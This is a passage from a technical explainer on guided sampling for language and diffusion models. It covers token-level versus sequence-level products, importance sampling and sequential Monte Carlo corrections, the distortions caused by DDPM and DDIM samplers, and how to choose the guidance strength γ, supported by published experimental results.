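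A good divisor is often easier to find than a good numerator. Lu and colleagues point out that models with an unwanted trait are common, while a model that reliably avoids the trait and is otherwise unchanged is hard to get. A model with the trait can be quick to train, like the toxic-comment model in *DExperts*, and dividing by it steers better the less its training changed anything else.

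## Sampling from the product you wrote down

A numerator, a divisor and a strength define the tilted distribution, but we still have to draw outputs from it. The standard samplers for text and images draw from a different distribution because they multiply and divide at each step of generation, whereas the formula multiplies and divides the probabilities of whole outputs. This mismatch would exist even if both models were perfect.

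### A two-token example

Suppose two experts write texts of two tokens. The first token is *a* or *b*, and both experts give each a probability of 0.5. The second is *x* or *y*. After *b*, both experts give *x* 0.9 and *y* 0.1. After *a*, expert 1 gives *x* 0.9 and *y* 0.1, but expert 2 gives *x* 0.1 and *y* 0.9.

| Text | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Product | Sequence-level | Token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
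| ax | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.250 |
| ay | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.250 |
| bx | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.81 | 0.494 |
| by | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

The sequence-level product multiplies the probabilities of whole texts and rescales once. Its samples start with *a* 18 percent of the time, because the experts assign different probabilities to both texts that begin with *a*. The token-level product, which we get by adding logits, starts with *a* 50 percent of the time. The experts assign the same probabilities to the first token and differ only on the second, when *a* is already written and the sampler can only pick *x* or *y* at even odds.

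To get the first token right, the sampler would have to multiply each candidate's token-level product by the total product of everything that could follow it. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives this rule for a single model raised to a power. In our example, the total is 0.18 after a and 0.82 after b, which is the sequence-level answer. For a real text, the total is a sum over every possible continuation, which nobody can compute.

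However, the sampler does compute a smaller total at every step, when it rescales the next-token probabilities to sum to one. If we call this normaliser Zₜ at step t, the exact relation, which *PoEM* (2026) states, is

sequence-level(y) = token-level(y) × Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T ÷ Z

where Z is the same for every text. The two distributions are therefore equal only if the product of the normalisers is the same for every text. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.18 for texts that begin with a and 0.5 × 0.82 for those that begin with b. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same for a single model: lowering the temperature raises each token's probability to a power, but this generally doesn't raise the probability of the whole text to that power.

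With division, the error goes the other way. When expert 1 is the numerator, expert 2 is the divisor and γ = 2, the sequence-level product starts with *a* 89 percent of the time, because the text *ax* has a ratio of nine to one, far above the others. The token-level product still starts with *a* half the time, and would at any strength, because both models give the first token the same probabilities. If the log-ratio is a reward, *ax* has the highest reward, and a model retrained with half the penalty would write *a* more often because it leads to *ax*. One difference between guiding an aligned language model and retraining it is therefore that token-level guidance leaves the probabilities of the first token unchanged when both models agree on them, however different the texts that follow.

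### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues measured the difference on GPT-2, using the prompts about a favourite physicist and a favourite author. They collected 200 completions with a beam search, which repeatedly extended the partial texts with the highest token-level product. They then scored each completion in two ways. The first score was its probability under the token-level product. For the second, they multiplied the whole completion's probabilities under the two prompts and rescaled the results across the 200 completions.

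Compared with the sequence-level product, the token-level product gave too much probability to generic completions such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Words like "a" and "my" are likely after either prompt, so the token-level product gives them high probability at the first step, even though few of the sentences they begin are likely after both prompts.

To find out which score better reflected what a user would want, the researchers gave GPT-2 the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The probabilities under this prompt had a correlation of 0.958 with the sequence-level product and 0.090 with the token-level product, and the second correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test used a single pair of prompts on a small, old model, so the gap may be much narrower elsewhere. But the two-token example predicts this error, and it affects the start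 of a text, where a wrong choice is hardest to undo.

### Adding noise and multiplying do not commute

For diffusion, the error comes from the order in which the distributions are multiplied and noised. Du and colleagues pointed out that adding two models' scores multiplies distributions that are already noisy, while the sampler needs them to be multiplied before noise is added.

The order of multiplying experts and adding noise matters, as two bell curves show. Suppose each expert has variance 1. Their product has variance 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 brings it to 1.5. If we add the noise first, each expert has variance 2, and their product has variance 1. A sampler that adds the noisy experts' scores therefore uses the score of a distribution that is too narrow. Multiplying the noisy experts counts the noise twice, once for each expert. It also allows the noisy image to come from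 a different clean image under each expert, although the finished image has to satisfy both.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, worked out what this does to guidance in a case that can be solved exactly. The data follow a bell curve centred on zero, with variance 2 without a label and variance 1 with one. The tilted distribution is then a bell curve with variance 2/(γ+1). They compared it with the output of two standard samplers, both using the exact scores. DDPM, which adds a little fresh noise at every step, gives a variance of (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ−1). DDIM, which is deterministic once it has its starting noise, gives 2^(1−γ).

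| γ | Tilted distribution | Guided DDPM | Guided DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.388 | 0.250 |
| 7.5 | 0.235 | 0.143 | 0.011 |

Without guidance, all three agree. At γ = 7.5, a common setting for image generators, DDPM's variance is about 40 percent too small and DDIM's is too small by a factor of 21. So the same two models at the same guidance strength can give very different amounts of variety depending on the sampler.

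The error can shift or skew the samples as well as make the distribution too sharp. In Bradley and Nakkiran's second example, the data form two well-separated clusters and the label picks one of them. Dividing by the unlabelled distribution should change almost nothing, because within its own cluster the labelled distribution is already proportional to the unlabelled one. But at high noise the clusters overlap, so the two scores differ. Both samplers end up with a shifted mean, and DDIM's output is also lopsided. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* solves a case in which the labelled distribution itself has several clusters, and finds that guidance exaggerates their features while pulling samples towards a single point.

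### What guidance does at each step

If guided samplers don't draw from the tilted distribution, it would help to know what they do instead. Bradley and Nakkiran have an answer for DDPM. Write s_c for the score with the label and s_u for the score without it. In the limit of very small steps, guided DDPM moves the image in proportion to γs_c + (1−γ)s_u and adds fresh noise. A plain DDIM step for the labelled model moves it in proportion to half of s_c. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

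γs_c + (1−γ)s_u − ½s_c = ½[(2γ−1)s_c + (2−2γ)s_u]

The expression in square brackets is the guided score at strength 2γ−1. Moving along half a score and adding matching noise is one step of Langevin dynamics, which converges to the distribution whose score it follows if repeated for long enough. Each step of guided DDPM is therefore an unguided denoising step (the predictor) plus a small push towards a noisy tilted distribution (the corrector), whose strength is 5 when γ = 3.

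A single push at each noise level doesn't get the sampler all the way to that distribution. When Bradley and Nakkiran took more Langevin steps per level with Stable Diffusion XL, the guidance looked stronger and the images generally improved. With enough steps, images were sometimes good even at γ = 1, so part of the benefit credited to guidance may come from better sampling. The result doesn't cover DDIM, which people use more often. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes a similar push in the older method that uses a separate classifier. As the guidance strength rises, the sampler's path bends further away from the boundary where the classifier is unsure.

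### Correcting text with weights

The relation between the two products also lets us correct the token-level one using importance sampling. We generate several texts with the token-level product and weight each one by its normalisers multiplied together, which the sampler computes anyway. Picking one text with probability proportional to its weight then gives an approximate sample from the sequence-level product, and the approximation improves with the number of texts.

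Its drawback is that it spends as much computation on texts that went wrong at the first token as on good ones. Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation instead:

1. Start several copies of the prompt, called particles, with equal weights.
2. Compute the token-level product for each particle, multiply the particle's weight by the normaliser, and draw its next token.
3. If the weights have become too unequal, draw a new set of particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to weight, and make the weights equal again. Particles with high weights get duplicated and those with low weights mostly disappear.
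4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every particle has finished, then pick one in proportion to its weight.

In the two-token example, half of the particles start with a. The next step multiplies their weights by 0.18 and the other particles' weights by 0.82, so after resampling about 18 percent of the particles start with a, as they should.

The usual measure of how unequal the weights are in step 3 is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights). It equals the number of particles if all weights are equal, and 1 if one particle has all the weight. Chan and colleagues resampled when it fell below 90 percent of the number of particles.

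They used 10 particles, because the approximation stopped improving much somewhere between 10 and 25. On a word-sorting task with the model Phi-4, the better of two prompts and the token-level product of both each got 26.2 percent right, while the corrected product got 28.5. The corrected product also beat the better prompt in most other combinations of task and model, though not on multiple-choice questions. Generating a JSON document with Llama 3.1 8B took 0.33 seconds with one prompt, 1.93 with the token-level product, 4.62 with 10 particles and 19.54 with 75. Combining models with different vocabularies was much slower, at 76 to 155 seconds with 10 particles, because the sampler has to work byte by byte.

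Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, used the same approach to multiply a language model by checks on its output, such as whether a partly written program runs without errors. They tested it on writing data-science code and database queries, inferring goals, and designing molecules. Sequential Monte Carlo, using a fifth to a tenth as many particles, did better than applying the checks only at the end. They also estimated how far each method's outputs were from the sequence-level product, and found that the most accurate methods were closest to it.

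The two papers differ on how much resampling helps. Loula and colleagues found that it improved results. When Chan and colleagues switched it off in a test, accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the gain came from the weights. The tasks probably explain the difference. A program that fails halfway gives a clear reason to drop a particle, but two prompts for the same task rarely give one as clear.

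Neither paper tested a divisor, and I expect division to be harder. A normaliser can't exceed one when the exponents are positive and sum to at least one, but with γ above 1 it is at least one, has no upper limit, and grows as the two models' predictions move apart. In the earlier example with γ = 2, it is 8.1 after a and 1 after b. When weights vary this much, one particle soon has nearly all the weight.

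### Correcting diffusion

For diffusion models, Du and colleagues proposed a fix that takes several Langevin steps at each noise level, using the combined score, before moving to the next. The combined score is the correct score for the product of the noisy distributions. That product differs from the noisy version of the intended product, but the two match once the noise is gone, so a sampler that stays close to the product of the noisy distributions at every level ends up sampling from the intended product.

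The gains were largest when steering an ImageNet model with a classifier. Ordinary sampling produced an image of the requested class 18.6 percent of the time. Langevin steps raised this to 65.8 percent, and a more elaborate method that gives the image momentum raised it to 89.9 percent, with better image quality. Another test used a product of models that each fix the position of one object. All five objects were in the right place in 57.4 percent of images with ordinary sampling and 62.3 percent with the momentum method. Extra denoising steps don't have the same effect. On simple two-dimensional data, an ordinary sampler with the same computation still did much worse than the corrected samplers. The more sophisticated samplers can take five times as long as ordinary sampling.

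Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, instead brought weights and resampling to diffusion. They worked out how the tilted distribution ought to change as the noise falls, subtracted the change that the guided sampler actually produces, and turned what was left into a weight:

1. Start a batch of images from random noise.
2. Move every image by one ordinary guided step.
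3. Increase the logarithm of each image's weight by ½σ² × γ(γ−1) × ‖s_c − s_u‖² × the length of the step, where σ² is the amount of noise that the sampler adds per unit of time.
4. Resample the batch in proportion to the weights, and go back to step 2 until no noise is left.

Computing the squared distance in step 3 takes no further network evaluations, because the sampler already has both scores. As with text, γ above 1 favours outputs on which the two models differ. When γ is between 0 and 1, the factor γ(γ−1) is negative, so disagreement counts against an image.

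Skreta and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion XL with eight prompts, each asking for two objects in different colours, which image models often get wrong. They first used batches of 64 images, but resampling filled each batch with near copies of one image. They therefore kept only one image per batch, which took 64 times the usual computation per image. With a relaxed version, which divides the weights by a constant and resamples during only part of the process, a batch of 1,024 gave about 16 distinct images.

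| Method | γ | Match to the prompt (CLIP) | Predicted human preference (ImageReward) | Objects and colours correct (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 7.5 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Corrected | 5.5 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Corrected, relaxed | 5.5 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The correction clearly helped with objects and colours, but the relaxed version scored best on every measure, even though it approximates the tilted distribution less faithfully. The comparison also didn't test ordinary guidance with selection from 64 images, so it doesn't show that the correction is the best use of the extra computation.

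The same method for plain products helped design molecules that should bind to two proteins at once. With both models' distributions squared, correction raised the combined binding score from 68.1 to 75.5, but the diversity of the molecules fell from 0.88 to 0.81, and the share that were valid and unique fell from 94 to 88 percent.

### Why the number of samples grows exponentially

That batch of near copies reflects a general limit of importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about e^KL samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the proposal, the distribution we draw from.

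A typical output of the target is about e^KL times more probable under the target than under the proposal, so we need about that many draws from the proposal before such outputs appear at the right rate. Until then, we are only reweighting outputs that are all unusual for the target.

The divergence tends to build up with length. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples is equivalent to tossing a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time under the target and 50 percent under the proposal. Each toss adds only 0.02 to the divergence, but e^KL is about 7 for 100 tosses, about 24,000 for 500, and more than 500 million for 1,000. If the token-level product differed from the sequence-level one by this much per token, 10 particles would be enough for a short database query but far too few for a long answer.

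Resampling during generation helps because it corrects a small mismatch at a time. It can't help when the first tokens decide the outcome but the evidence arrives much later. By then, earlier rounds of resampling may have removed every particle with the right opening, and copying the remaining particles won't restore it.

It is also hard to tell when we have drawn too few samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging accuracy by the variance of the samples. If no draw has landed where the target has most of its probability, the weights can look nearly equal, which wrongly suggests that we have enough samples. The effective sample size is computed from the same weights, so it can mislead in the same way.

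Estimating the probability of a rare event, such as a tilted distribution producing something harmful, has its own threshold for the number of weighted samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this threshold depends on the divergence from the proposal to the target *restricted to the harmful outputs*, and *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines the condition. If ordinary guided sampling hardly ever produces those outputs, the number of samples needed can be enormous.

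### Whether exact sampling is worth having

Exact sampling may not be the right goal, even when there is enough compute for it. Bradley and Nakkiran point out that people judge guidance by how good the outputs look, and samples from another distribution can look better than samples from the true one. People already like the images that uncorrected guidance produces, and a sampler that matched the formula more closely might produce images they like less.

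The evidence from language models is mixed. The simplest case is a single model raised to a power, with no divisor. According to *Power-SMC* (2026), Karan and Du obtained strong gains in reasoning by sampling from the sequence-level power. Their method repeatedly rewrites a text from some position onwards and keeps or rejects the new version. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method on competition mathematics, using Qwen3-4B-Base and the power 4, and found little benefit. On 30 problems from 2025, the method solved 13.8 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for always taking the most likely token. On 90 older problems, it solved 10.0 percent, compared with 11.1 percent. The method also nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7 to 13.1 percent, and the share that never reached a final answer, from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. A likely explanation is that the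 model gives repetitive texts too much probability, and a better sampler finds them more reliably.

*PoEM* provides a more direct test for alignment. It multiplies models trained on separate rewards to predict the model that training on the combined reward would produce. Reweighting token-level samples to match the sequence-level product, which in theory should be the better prediction, barely changed the reward. It also moved the result further from the target model in all six settings, significantly so in five. The test used 16 prompts and responses of 96 tokens, so longer texts might behave differently. Still, real training doesn't reach the ideal optimum, and sampling more exactly from a formula that assumes it does may not bring us closer to the trained model.

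I think the value of more accurate sampling depends on how much we trust the formula. If two experts each describe a condition that the output must meet, as when we want a valid program or a person who is both a physicist and an author, then the sequence-level product is the right target, and the results of Chan, Loula and their colleagues suggest that a better approximation is worth the extra computation. When γ is well above 1, the formula extrapolates from two imperfect models, so exact sampling reproduces their errors along with the intended trait. I wouldn't spend that computation without a test showing that it helps.

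A property proved for the tilted distribution, such as its equivalence to retraining with a weaker penalty, may not hold for the outputs of a token-level or guided diffusion sampler. Safety tests should therefore use the exact sampler that will run in deployment. An operator who later switches from DDPM to DDIM, or adds particles, needs to test the system again, even though the models and γ are the same.

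## Setting the guidance strength

After choosing two models and a sampler, we have to decide how large to make γ. Raising γ usually improves fidelity, meaning that individual outputs match the condition better and look more convincing. It also usually reduces diversity, meaning that the outputs cover less of the true variety. Both effects appear even when the two models are bell curves.

### What γ does to two bell curves

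Suppose the numerator is a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1, and the divisor is one with mean 0 and variance 4. Up to a constant, the logarithm of a bell curve with mean m and variance v is −(x−m)²/(2v). The logarithm of the tilted distribution is therefore

−γ(x−1)²/2 − (1−γ)x²/8

plus a constant. This is quadratic in x, so the tilted distribution is also a bell curve, with mean 4γ/(3γ+1) and variance 4/(3γ+1).

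| γ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 0.13 |

At γ = 3, the mean has moved past the numerator's mean, away from the divisor, and the variance has shrunk to 0.4. As γ grows further, the distribution concentrates around x = 4/3, where the log-ratio is highest.

The difference in means causes the overshoot, and the difference in variances causes the narrowing. If both bell curves had variance 1, the tilted mean would equal γ and the variance would stay at 1. If both had mean 1, the tilted mean would stay at 1, but the distribution would still narrow.

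When the divisor is narrower than the numerator, guidance widens the distribution. With a divisor variance of 0.5 instead of 4, the tilted variance is 1/(2−γ), which is 2 at γ = 1.5. From γ = 2 upwards, no tilted distribution exists. At γ = 3, for example, the formula gives values that grow like e^(x²/2) far from the centre, so no rescaling can make them sum to one. In general, if the numerator has variance n and the divisor has a smaller variance d, γ has to stay below n/(n−d).

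In this example, the target distribution doesn't exist at γ = 3, but a deterministic diffusion sampler with perfect scores still produces samples. They look ordinary and have a variance of 4.

### Image quality at different strengths

Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet by generating 50,000 images at each of 14 strengths. They used FID and the Inception Score, which comes from an image classifier and is high if the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. These are some of their results at 128 × 128 pixels:

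| γ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 4 | 19.77 | 407 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

Up to γ = 1.3, both scores improve. Beyond that, the Inception Score keeps rising while FID gets worse, and by γ = 2 FID is worse than without guidance. At 64 × 64 pixels, FID starts to worsen earlier. One model has its best FID, 1.55, at γ = 1.1, but at γ = 1.2 its FID is 2.04, worse than the 1.80 it gets without guidance. The best strength therefore differs between two similar models from the same researchers.

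Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in the images at γ = 4. They also warned that the loss of diversity could cause harm in deployed systems, where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

These results date from 2022, and many image generators have since run at much higher strengths, such as γ = 7.5. Those systems follow text prompts instead of class labels, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. People also tend to judge one picture at a time, and they can't see from a single picture what variety is missing.

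### Theories of what guided samplers produce

The tilted distribution explains only part of this, because guided samplers don't draw from it exactly. Several groups have worked out what the deterministic sampler produces instead, each under different assumptions.

*Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance* (Li, Wang and Qu, 2025) approximates the distribution of images in one class by a bell curve in many dimensions, and that of all images by another. Under this approximation, guidance has the same two effects as in one dimension. It shifts every sample roughly along the direction from the overall average image to the class average, and it stretches or shrinks the variation in each direction. Real diffusion networks behave much like this approximation while the noise is high or moderate.

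The amount of stretching depends on how much the class varies compared with all images. Suppose the class has variance a in some direction, all images have variance b, and the two bell curves share their main directions. A full run of the sampler multiplies the class's spread in that direction by (a/b)^((γ−1)/2). At γ = 3, a feature with twice as much variance in the class as in all images ends up with double its spread, and one with half as much variance ends up with half its spread. For the class "tench", a kind of fish, guidance brings out a person holding the fish, which is typical of photographs with that label. Directions where a > b are like the example with the narrow divisor, where the tilted distribution stops existing at high γ.

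Li, Wang and Qu then applied each part of the guidance separately to a real network that generates 64 × 64 pixel images, using ten classes. At high and moderate noise, the shift alone reproduced most of the effect of full guidance. Increasing its strength improved the match to real images up to a point, then made it worse. The shift adds the same offset to every image, which doesn't reduce their variance, but the offset grows with γ and eventually outweighs the differences between them. The stretching and shrinking had a smaller effect, but they left the layout of the images intact and remained useful over a wider range of strengths.

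*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studies classes that don't overlap. In its main example, one class lies in an interval to the right of zero on a line, and the other lies in the mirror-image interval on the left. As in Bradley and Nakkiran's example of two separated clusters, γ doesn't change the tilted distribution, but the classes overlap at high noise, so guidance still moves the samples. It pushes them toward the end of their interval farthest from zero, and at high γ nearly all of them land close to that end.

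Chidambaram and colleagues also considered imperfect models. At high γ, a sample first moves beyond the edge of its interval and then comes back. There is almost no training data out there, so the network's errors can be large without adding much to its average error. They constructed a case in which, however small the average error, a high enough γ leaves nearly all samples outside the range of real data. The γ that is enough for this rises extremely slowly as the error shrinks, so in this worst case better training gives little protection.

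The saturated colours may arise partly because some pixel values fall outside the valid range of 0 to 255. The software has to clip these values, which produces extreme colours. Chidambaram and colleagues measured how far pixel values strayed outside this range on an ImageNet model. Of the strengths they tried, γ = 5 was the highest that kept all values in range, and the images also looked best to them at that strength. They judged a small number of images by eye, and their guidance used a separate classifier, so γ = 5 may not suit other systems.

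In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the divisor is the cruder of the two models. Their numerator consists of several clusters, such as dogs facing left and dogs facing right. Their divisor is a single bell curve centred among the clusters. All clusters are equally far from its centre and have the same shape as the divisor.

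Under these assumptions, they derive an exact formula for the sampler's output. Guidance turns out to move samples exactly as an unguided sampler would for an *enlarged* mixture, in which each cluster is γ times as far from the centre and has γ times the variance. But to produce the enlarged mixture, the sampler would have to start from noise with γ times the usual variance, and it actually starts from ordinary noise. Small starting noises are therefore too common and large ones too rare. To account for this, we multiply the enlarged mixture by

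exp(−(γ−1)/(2γ) × ‖z‖²)

up to a constant, where z is the starting noise that leads to a given output, scaled so that ordinary noise has variance 1. This weight is highest for the image that the sampler makes from zero noise, a kind of prototype for the prompt. Guidance therefore exaggerates the features of each cluster and at the same time draws the outputs towards one prototype. The pull has a limit, because (γ−1)/(2γ) is already 1/3 at γ = 3 and never exceeds 1/2.

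Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on the image generator FLUX-Klein-9B, using prompts whose images split between two versions at γ = 1, such as an animal facing left or right. For each prompt, they generated images from the same 512 starting noises at strengths from 1 to 12 and had a vision-language model label them. They found the prototype by removing the coarse structure from the starting noise, because exactly zero noise gives malformed images. The share of images that matched the prototype rose with γ, but some images of the other version remained even at high strengths. Their main results cover only the five prompts with the largest increase, so they are better evidence that the share rises than of how much it typically rises.

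### Why the theories differ

The theories mostly disagree because they assume different divisors.

| Theory | Numerator | Divisor | Effect of a high γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and Qu | one bell curve | one bell curve with a different mean and shape | shifts all samples, stretches some features and shrinks others |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | one class | that class plus others, clearly separated | pushes samples to the edge furthest from the other classes |
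| Pfrommer and colleagues | several clusters | one bell curve centred among them | exaggerates each cluster and favours one prototype |

The first theory can't describe one version of an image crowding out another, because its numerator is a single bell curve with no separate clusters. The second theory's divisor includes other classes to move away from, but the third's doesn't. The edge and the prototype may even be the same place, if the prototype for a class lies on the side furthest from the other classes.

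How realistic each theory is depends on the data. Chidambaram and colleagues saw samples swing out and come back when they generated handwritten digits, which are easy to separate, but not when they generated ImageNet photographs. A crude divisor seems closer to how image generators work, because their images are much worse without a label or prompt. But Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that giving the divisor the same shape as a cluster is unrealistic, and that their theory may stop applying if unlabelled models improve. They also describe an analysis by Pavasovic and colleagues (2025) in which the overshoot and the narrowing fade as the number of dimensions grows, so one-dimensional examples may exaggerate both.

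None of these theories gives the best γ, because it depends on the size of the errors that guidance corrects, which we can only find out by measuring.

### Strength in language models

Sanchez and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off for their prompt-based guidance on 164 Python programming problems. They recorded how many problems the model solved in one attempt, and how many it solved at least once in 100 attempts. The first figure measures fidelity. The second also depends on diversity, because a hard problem may need an unusual program. These are the results for CodeGen-350M, a model with 350 million parameters:

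| γ | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved in 100 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 20.1 |
| 1.25 | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| 1.5 | 10.9 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 17.6 |

The gain at γ = 1.1 is little more than one problem out of 164, so it could be chance. The loss of diversity is larger, and it grows with every increase in γ, starting with the smallest. Sanchez and colleagues found many problems that the model solved occasionally without guidance and never with it. They also measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. In Falcon-7B, γ = 1.5 lowered the average entropy from 5.4 to 4.7. Guidance also changed the order of the most likely tokens, which lowering the temperature can't do.

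The best strength varies a lot between tasks. At γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B improved from 73.6 to 81.3 percent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but fell from 56.0 to 52.7 percent on trivia questions. In a chatbot test, the numerator had an edited system prompt, such as an instruction to answer sadly, and the divisor had the default one. People compared guided and unguided answers at strengths from 1 to 6. At γ = 3, they judged the guided answer better at following the system prompt 75 percent of the time, and about as relevant to the user's question. Relevance declined from γ = 4 upward. The 611 votes were spread over all strengths, so the exact peak is uncertain.

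For safety, the more relevant pair is an aligned model and its reference. In the DeRa experiments, Liu and colleagues tried guidance strengths (γ) of 2, 5 and 10 on a summarisation model, and an automatic judge compared the summaries of 1,000 test posts. Raising γ above 1 gave better summaries than the aligned model, as did retraining with a weaker penalty, which suggests the original penalty was too strong.

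Output on other tasks broke down at these strengths. Liu and colleagues had trained a model to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. In their example, it did this well at γ = 2, but at γ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. They also asked the chat model Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card. The reference model gave instructions, and the aligned model advised against making one. At γ = 10, the model still refused, but its text had missing spaces and garbled words. These are single examples, but the second shows how a test that only counts refusals could rate a broken model as safe.

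The image results lead us to expect a small gain at low strengths, a decline at higher ones, and a steady loss of diversity. The programming results fit this pattern. For aligned models, the examples confirm that very high strengths damage quality, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure diversity, so we don't know how much of it an aligned model loses as γ rises.

### How to choose γ

Since the best value depends on the models, the sampler and the task, it has to come from tests on the system itself:

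1. Keep the models, sampler, temperature and number of steps fixed. Test several values just above 1, such as 1.1, 1.25 and 1.5, as well as larger ones. If Ho and Salimans had tried only 1, 2 and 4, FID would have risen from 7.27 to 7.86 and 19.77, and guidance would have seemed purely harmful.
2. Use the same prompts and the same random seeds or starting noises at every strength, and count how many outputs change. Pfrommer and colleagues did this with their 512 noises. With independent samples, 512 images only measure a share near 50 percent to within about 4 points either way.
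3. Measure fidelity on single outputs, for example by how often a program runs correctly or how often people find that an image matches its prompt. A scoring model shouldn't be one that helped to train the numerator.
4. Measure diversity among many outputs for the *same* prompt. For text, this can be the share of problems solved in 100 attempts, or the number of different answers. For images, a common choice is recall, the share of real images that resemble at least one generated image.
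5. Count broken outputs separately, such as clipped pixels, endless repetition or garbled words.
6. Plot fidelity against diversity, with one point for each γ.

Diversity needs to be measured within each prompt because variety between prompts can hide a loss of variety within them. A generator that made only one perfect picture for each ImageNet class would get an excellent Inception Score, since its images would be easy to classify and cover every class. If Ho and Salimans had chosen the guidance strength by that score alone, they would have picked γ = 5, the highest they tested.

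FID depends on both fidelity and diversity, so it can't show which of them has changed. In the ImageNet results, FID is nearly the same without guidance (γ = 1) as at γ = 2, but the Inception Score rises from 82 to 298, so the unguided images are varied but often unclear, and guidance makes them clear but less varied.

Scores that measure only an answer's form can also mislead. When Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on arithmetic word problems, low strengths increased both the share of answers in the required format and the share that were correct. At high strengths, answers stayed in the required format, but fewer were correct.

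A value of γ is worth considering only if no other value beats it on both axes of the plot. For CodeGen-350M, this leaves only 1 and 1.1, because every higher value solves fewer problems than γ = 1.1 both in one attempt and in 100. A tool that shows the user a single program might use γ = 1.1, while one that writes 100 programs and tests them all should leave guidance off (γ = 1). If several values remain, the lowest one that reaches the required fidelity is usually best, since a higher one gives up diversity for unneeded fidelity.

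Even at a good position on this plot, guidance can change how often different groups appear or how often a model refuses harmless requests, so both need separate tests. It is best to run all of these tests before building the strength into a new model. According to Pfrommer and colleagues, developers routinely train a single network to imitate a guided sampler so that they no longer need the second model, and that network reproduces any distortion that guidance introduced.

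### Guiding at only some noise levels

A diffusion sampler can change γ from step to step. Li, Wang and Qu found that guidance at high noise changes the overall layout of an image, while guidance at low noise mainly refines details. In *C^2FG*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues derive limits on how far the scores with and without the label can differ at each noise level, and use them to explain why a fixed strength works less well. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) applied guidance only in a middle interval of noise levels, and reported that this improved both individual images and the match to the real distribution.

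The two bell curves from the start of this section, with a divisor variance of 4, show one way that guiding only over an interval of noise levels can help. With perfect scores and γ = 3 at all noise levels, a deterministic sampler gives a mean of 1.50 and a variance of 0.06. If we guide only while the standard deviation of the noise is between 2 and 0.5, the mean is 1.26 and the variance is 0.22. Guiding at all levels with γ lowered to about 2.1 gives the same variance, but a mean of 1.40. For the same narrowing, the interval reduces the overshoot by about a third. At high noise, both bell curves are almost equally wide, so guidance there mostly shifts the mean, and skipping those steps avoids much of the shift.

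Guiding only in an interval also saves computation, because outside the interval the sampler needs only the numerator. But the operator has to choose the interval's two endpoints as well as γ, and the best γ for an interval will usually differ from the best γ for guiding at all levels.

### Changing the starting noise

Li, Wang and Qu went further and removed guidance from the sampling steps. Instead, they shifted the average of the starting noise in the direction of the class. This still improved image quality, and it needs no second model during sampling.

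According to the theory of Pfrommer and colleagues, starting with noise of γ times the usual variance should restore diversity. The pull towards the prototype arises because the usual starting noise is too small for the enlarged mixture. With the larger noise, each cluster should get back the share of outputs it had at γ = 1 while keeping its exaggerated features. When the researchers tried this on FLUX at strengths up to 4, the images had obvious flaws because the network had not been trained on such strong noise. However, the images from ordinary noise were more uniform in layout and style, as the theory predicts. Developers would probably have to train the network on the larger noise to use it in practice.

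## Scoring tokens by a ratio when probabilities are small

A higher γ gives the ratio between the two models more weight in the choice of each token. This is risky because the ratios are least reliable for improbable tokens. In the three-token example, raising γ from 2 to 5 moves a token into first place even though the aligned model gave it a probability of only 4 percent.

| Token | Aligned | Aligned ÷ reference | Tilted, γ = 2 | Tilted, γ = 5 |
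|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.66 | 1.69 | 0.783 | 0.345 |
| C | 0.04 | 4.00 | 0.112 | 0.653 |

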